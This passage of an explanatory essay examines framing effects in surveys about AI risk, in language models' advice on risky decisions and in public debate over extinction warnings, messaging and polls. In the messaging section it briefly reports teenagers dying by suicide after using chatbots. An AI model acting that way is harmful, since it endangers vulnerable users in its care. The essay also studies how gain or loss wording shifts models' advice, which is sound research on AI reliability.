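A smaller survey compared fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions on another subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when AI systems would be able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. After fitting curves to the answers, they found no significant difference between the two forms (p = .882). The raw answers differed more for distant dates. The median researcher gave a 70% probability for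 2100 in the fixed-years form, but named 2100 as the year with a 90% probability in the fixed-probabilities form. Respondents could not answer "never" in the fixed-probabilities form, which may have made the dates earlier. The effect of the question's form may therefore depend on the subject and on which answers the survey allows.

### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues. When 912 college graduates gave probabilities as percentages, their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the blank in "1 in X" after reading ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for a person being killed by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president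 of the United States. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time. The two formats are equivalent, since 5% and 1 in 20 are the same number, but "1 in X" makes tiny probabilities much easier to write. The examples add information by reminding people how rare some familiar events are, and they also give people numbers to copy or adjust. The answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds in the newborn president example, which suggests that some people used the examples as a scale. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, with each format appearing both with and without the examples.

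One of the institute's researchers, replying in a personal capacity to a forum post about another survey, argued that the result is not really a framing effect. In the researcher's view, framing is mainly about how a question is phrased, while this result shows how hard it is to measure people's beliefs about very unlikely events. The distinction is useful because part of the change may come from a better or worse way of measuring those beliefs. But we still don't know which median to believe, and neither can be reported as the public's view without a note on how the researchers obtained it.

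AI Impacts thinks the same problem is unlikely to affect AI researchers who say 5%. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all those answers stood for minuscule ones. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who had not, and Grace knew of only one study that had found the effect. These are good arguments against rounding as an explanation, but they are weaker against the possibility that some people have only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely and choose whatever number sounds small in the format they are given. Giving AI researchers the "1 in X" version of the question would settle more than further argument.

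### When a share of votes became a probability

In 2025 another dispute about wording arose, over how the institute had reported the expert panel's answers. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

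*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Likewise, a panellist who is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between two scenarios, and that the panel will split evenly between them, should predict a 50% share for each. The predicted share equals the probability only if all the panellists will agree in 2030 and each forecaster averages over the possible outcomes. In that case, a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for "rapid" gives an expected share of 23%.

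One of the report's authors defended the question, arguing that it lets the institute check the answers later and reward accurate ones. But the institute changed the text by early December 2025, after an exchange with the blogger titotal, who explains the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake was not a framing effect, because the panel answered only one version of the question and the two descriptions of the result mean different things.

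The forum post also objected that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, which might have led panellists to expect more progress. The report's author replied that the phrase "best matching" let panellists choose "slow" even if they expected slower progress than that scenario described. Because there was only one set of scenarios, neither side could show how much the choice of scenarios affected the forecasts.

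### Advice from language models

People increasingly ask language models for advice on decisions like these, and wording affects the models' answers too. In 2023, Binz and Schulz reported a framing effect in GPT-3, and two studies from late 2026 examine more recent models.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested how models advise people on 240 risky decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. They wrote each decision with four probabilities of success, each with neutral, gain and loss versions, which made 2,880 prompts. A gain version might mention an 80% chance of success, and the loss version a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

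Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of 6,644 complete groups. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. Usually the answer moved from uncertain under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording (1,301 groups) or from "yes" to uncertain (681 groups), so the loss wording made the advice more cautious in about nine out of ten changes.

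Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt three times on three of the models, using 32 of the scenarios reworded as ordinary conversation. Answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, while answers to gain and loss wordings differed 34.3% of the time, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect. The study did not compare the models with human decision makers, but three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They rated the answers to loss wordings as presenting more risk and being more directive.

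The two wordings are closer to equivalent here than in the disease problem, because each gives the probability of one of two outcomes and the reader can subtract to find the other. Even so, a user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about failing, and a human adviser might reasonably take that into account. But a patient who copies a failure rate from a leaflet has not revealed any such worry, and would get more cautious advice only because of how the leaflet's writer expressed the figure.

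The most effective remedy was to state both probabilities in a standard form. In the conversational test, this reduced changes of advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them reduced the changes only to 22.8%. The standard form works partly by removing most of the difference between the prompts, so the result does not show that the models became less sensitive to wording. That may not matter to someone designing an advice service, since software can restate the figures before they reach the model. Zhang and colleagues add that consistent advice can still be bad.

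The second study, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), was closer to the disease problem. It gave models four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a sure option that saved a third of what was at stake and a gamble that saved everything or nothing. Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points the share of sure choices fell when the wording changed from gains to losses.

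| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, five of the six gaps were well above the roughly 28 points that Many Labs found in people. With cards, the gap usually shrank, but this is weak evidence that information protects against framing, because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble and could push a model towards the sure option under either wording. The prompt format also changed when cards were available. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario with the sentence "400 people will die for certain". The models may have recognised a textbook problem or reacted to the mention of deaths.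 The two versions also have the same mismatch as in 1981.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened no card or one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. There was no clear gap when they had opened more cards. These results can't establish whether models are more susceptible to framing than people, because every student saw the outbreak and fund scenarios worded as gains, then the storm and wildfire scenarios worded as losses. Topic and order therefore changed along with the wording, and students also chose how many cards to open.

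It is unclear how much better models do when they reason before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only direct answers. They cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording and reasoning models were not. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both built to reason, changed their advice in about a third of the groups in Zhang and colleagues' study. The difference may come from the tasks. Ge and colleagues asked for a choice between risky options, where a model can calculate and compare averages. Zhang and colleagues asked for advice on whether to act, which a model can't settle by calculation without knowing what the user wants. Neither of the late-2026 studies tested the newest models, and Chandramouli and Gernand used one, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, only to write paraphrases of the scenarios.

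## Extinction, safety and present harms: how AI risk is presented

Public disputes about AI risk usually involve emphasis framing, where speakers choose which claims to stress, and rarely involve two wordings of the same fact. One speaker warns that AI could end humanity, while another warns that it is already harming people through biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. These are different claims, and both can be true.

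The charge of inconsistency made against people's answers to the disease problem therefore does not hold here. A voter who wants limits on new models after hearing the first speaker, and stronger discrimination law after hearing the second, has responded to two different messages, so description invariance does not apply. An emphasis frame can still mislead people if it is false or leaves out something that would have changed their minds.

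### Free speech or public order

In the standard experiment on emphasis framing, described in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed each participant one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan, and a second experiment with a simulated electronic news service gave the same result.

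Nelson and colleagues tested whether a story about public order works simply by bringing public order to mind. They found that the frames changed how important public order seemed to participants, but not how readily they thought of either value. That change could be reasonable, since a viewer who learns that a rally may turn violent has a better reason to care about order. It is less reasonable if the viewer gives order more weight only because an editor chose that angle.

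Each participant saw one story, but people who follow a real dispute usually hear from both sides. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman gave adults and students different mixes of arguments about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the frames' influence but did not remove it. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, while a strong frame usually beat a weak one, no matter how often people saw the weak one. A frame counted as strong if other people had found it persuasive, whether or not it was correct.

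Later evidence also suggests that single-frame experiments overstate the effects of framing in politics. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2020) combined 138 experiments and found medium effects on political attitudes, small effects when frames competed, and almost no effect on behaviour.

### The Statement on AI Risk and its critics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The sentence includes no probability, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

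*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two polls that used the statement's exact wording and found different levels of public agreement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

Critics objected to the emphasis on extinction. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that such talk distracts from demonstrated harms and suits the technology companies. Researchers can test the claim about distraction. The claim that such talk suits the companies concerns motives and commercial effects, and it could be true even if nobody was distracted.

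The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If so, critics cannot dismiss the risk of extinction just by calling it speculative, but would have to show that it is extremely unlikely. The principle does not determine how much attention the risk deserves compared with harms that are already happening.

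### The warnings of September 2026

The dispute returned in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that this figure was "not unreasonable". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

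In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) says that such warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies that hope to be among the most valuable in history need investors to believe that they have the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. On this view, even a sincere warning can sell the product, so proof of Coxon's sincerity would not refute Serazio's argument.

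Serazio's own evidence does not entirely support his argument, though. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment", so the companies stress usefulness when they pay for advertising. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, which would be unlikely if the sales pitch had worked. His argument is more plausible for investors than for customers, but he gives no figures for how either group responded.

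In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball (2026) is more concerned with authority. He writes that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best, and that this has let the industry set the terms of the debate. Decades of stories about intelligent machines made the public receptive, and few politicians or commentators feel able to question technologists' claims. In his view, the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities.

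Ball is right that knowing how to build a language model does not make someone an expert on whether a society could survive an attack. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that if AI helped someone design a lethal virus, the immediate danger would be the virus, and other sciences would have to judge whether such a virus is feasible. Benthall, who supports regulating AI, thinks anyone worried about this should also demand stronger public health institutions. He suggests that AI might only bring forward an invention that would have come anyway. But if AI also lets many more people attempt it, the danger would be greater as well as earlier.

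The people giving the warnings also have good replies. Fears of extinction are older than the share sales. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Benthall accepts that such fears helped to motivate many of the founders of AI companies. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Companies that only wanted publicity would be taking a risk by asking for a slowdown, because governments might impose one. Whether AI threatens humanity doesn't depend on who first framed it that way, so the probabilities still matter.

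Most Americans did not regard AI leaders' warnings of extinction as a marketing stunt. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a *Politico* poll of over 2,000 adults in which 26% said the warnings were a stunt. About two-thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. These figures show that the public found the warnings believable, but not whether the warnings are correct.

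### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All took part online between February and June 2024.

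Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, depending on their group. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from those of the control group.

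| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only three of these changes were significant: both in the first row and the rise of 0.18 in the second. The drop of 0.42 was in the direction the distraction claim predicts, but it just missed significance (p = .051) and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

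The result is strong evidence against one version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation. If anything, the first experiment suggests the opposite, since headlines about extinction also led people to rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes's social media announcement of it, which contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom", itself a frame. In a University of Zurich news item, Gilardi said that public discussion should not be "either-or".

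But critics such as *Nature*'s editors were also worried about what governments and journalists spend their time on. Even if readers can worry about both extinction and present harms, a parliament that debates one has less time for the other. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after one brief exposure, so their results cannot show how years of coverage affect budgets or legislation.

### An evening at Harvard

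Longer exposure seems to change people's views more, although the evidence is much weaker. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

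The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Of these 15 people, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk rose from 93% to 96%.

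The audience was unusual because they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their initial median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", whereas the researchers were not. The survey had no comparison group, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker was one of the survey's two authors. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the matched sample overstates the shift. The survey also does not isolate the effect of framing, because the audience heard an hour of arguments and could have changed their minds for good reasons.

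### Which message moves people to act?

Some campaigners who worry about extinction have concluded that they should talk about other topics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly picked the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about extinction came last.

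Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, attribute the poor performance of extinction messages partly to people's reluctance to think about death. Yet their focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, and the messages about children did well. The results fit better with their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives. The paper's summary calls extinction the worst theme "across all demographics", although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

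The method also limits what campaigners can learn from these results. It ranks messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message might persuade nobody, and people who find a message compelling may not sign a petition. Each theme was represented by only three sentences, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Respondents answered almost a year before Coxon's resignation put extinction back in the news.

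### Safety, security, innovation and the race with China

Governments also frame AI, sometimes through the names of their institutions. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. But according to the same announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

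Kyle's account implies that the two names describe the same work and differ only in their associations, but the rest of the announcement suggests that "security" means something narrower than "safety" and that the name reflects a change of policy. Both readings seem partly right, because the institute has continued to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. Even a purely verbal change would have leaked information about what ministers wanted to appear to care about. The United States made a similar change in June 2025, renaming its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

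In American politics, the most common argument against AI regulation is the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a speaker at a congressional hearing who wanted to beat China through innovation rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google likewise told the government that policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition". The paper argues that this framing turns a choice between many reasonable policies into a question of national survival.

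The race frame rests on claims that people can check, such as that a given rule would slow American companies, or that a lead of some months would make the United States safer. Some security concerns can also support regulation, since a government that fears AI-designed weapons has a reason to make companies test their models.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents chose between AI policies whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government to private authority, and international to national rules. The preference for safety held for all three uses of AI in the study and appeared in every country, although it was not statistically significant in China (p = .072).

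This shows what people want, but not how far a politician could change their views by talking about China. The design also presents safety and innovation as rival goals, and the two sides disagree partly about whether they are. To measure the effect of the frames, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear a safety, security, innovation or race argument, then ask everyone about the same law. Since the groups would hear different arguments, a difference in their answers would show persuasion, not necessarily error.

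### Advice on how to talk about AI

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies communication about social issues, thinks supporters of regulation often undermine their own case. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, its chief executive, Kendall-Taylor (2026), gives the example of Senator Chris Van Hollen, who compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream. If nothing can stop AI, there seems little point in trying to govern it. Kendall-Taylor sees the same problem in promises of inevitable prosperity and in predictions of doom.

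The institute advises describing AI as a product that people design and sell, explaining that its makers and its data have biases, and stressing that lawmakers can control the industry as they control others. It also warns against talking about AI systems as if they were human, because listeners then think about punishing the machine instead of regulating the company.

Kendall-Taylor writes that research since 2022 has identified messages that "shift thinking across party lines", but gives no sample sizes or effects, so it is hard to judge how well the advice works. Some of the advice also goes beyond wording. Coxon and Hinton doubt that people can keep control of advanced AI, and a campaigner who shares their doubts could not honestly offer that reassurance. Warnings of extinction need not be fatalistic. The title of Soares's book predicts disaster only *if* someone builds superintelligence,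 and the book argues for stopping. In the *Politico* poll, taken while such warnings were widely reported, 48% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development, which suggests that many had not given up.

### What the polls ask

Poll results on AI depend on how the question is worded and which answers it allows. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys that asked about AI in different ways. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Excluding the middle group, 85% were more concerned. A journalist could accurately report either that about half of Americans lean towards concern or that concerned Americans outnumber excited ones by almost six to one. All five surveys found more negative views than positive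 ones, so wording affects the percentages much more than the overall direction of opinion.

Other polls measure different things, so their results should not be expected to match. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Someone can believe that and still be excited about the technology. A single national figure also hides differences between parties. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

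Some questions also include arguments in the answer options. As Landymore describes the *Politico* poll, respondents could agree that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, or that development should continue because of its potential benefits. Asking about a pause without either reason might produce a figure other than 48%. Changes over time are easier to interpret, provided the question stays the same. Kendall-Taylor cites Gallup's finding that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.
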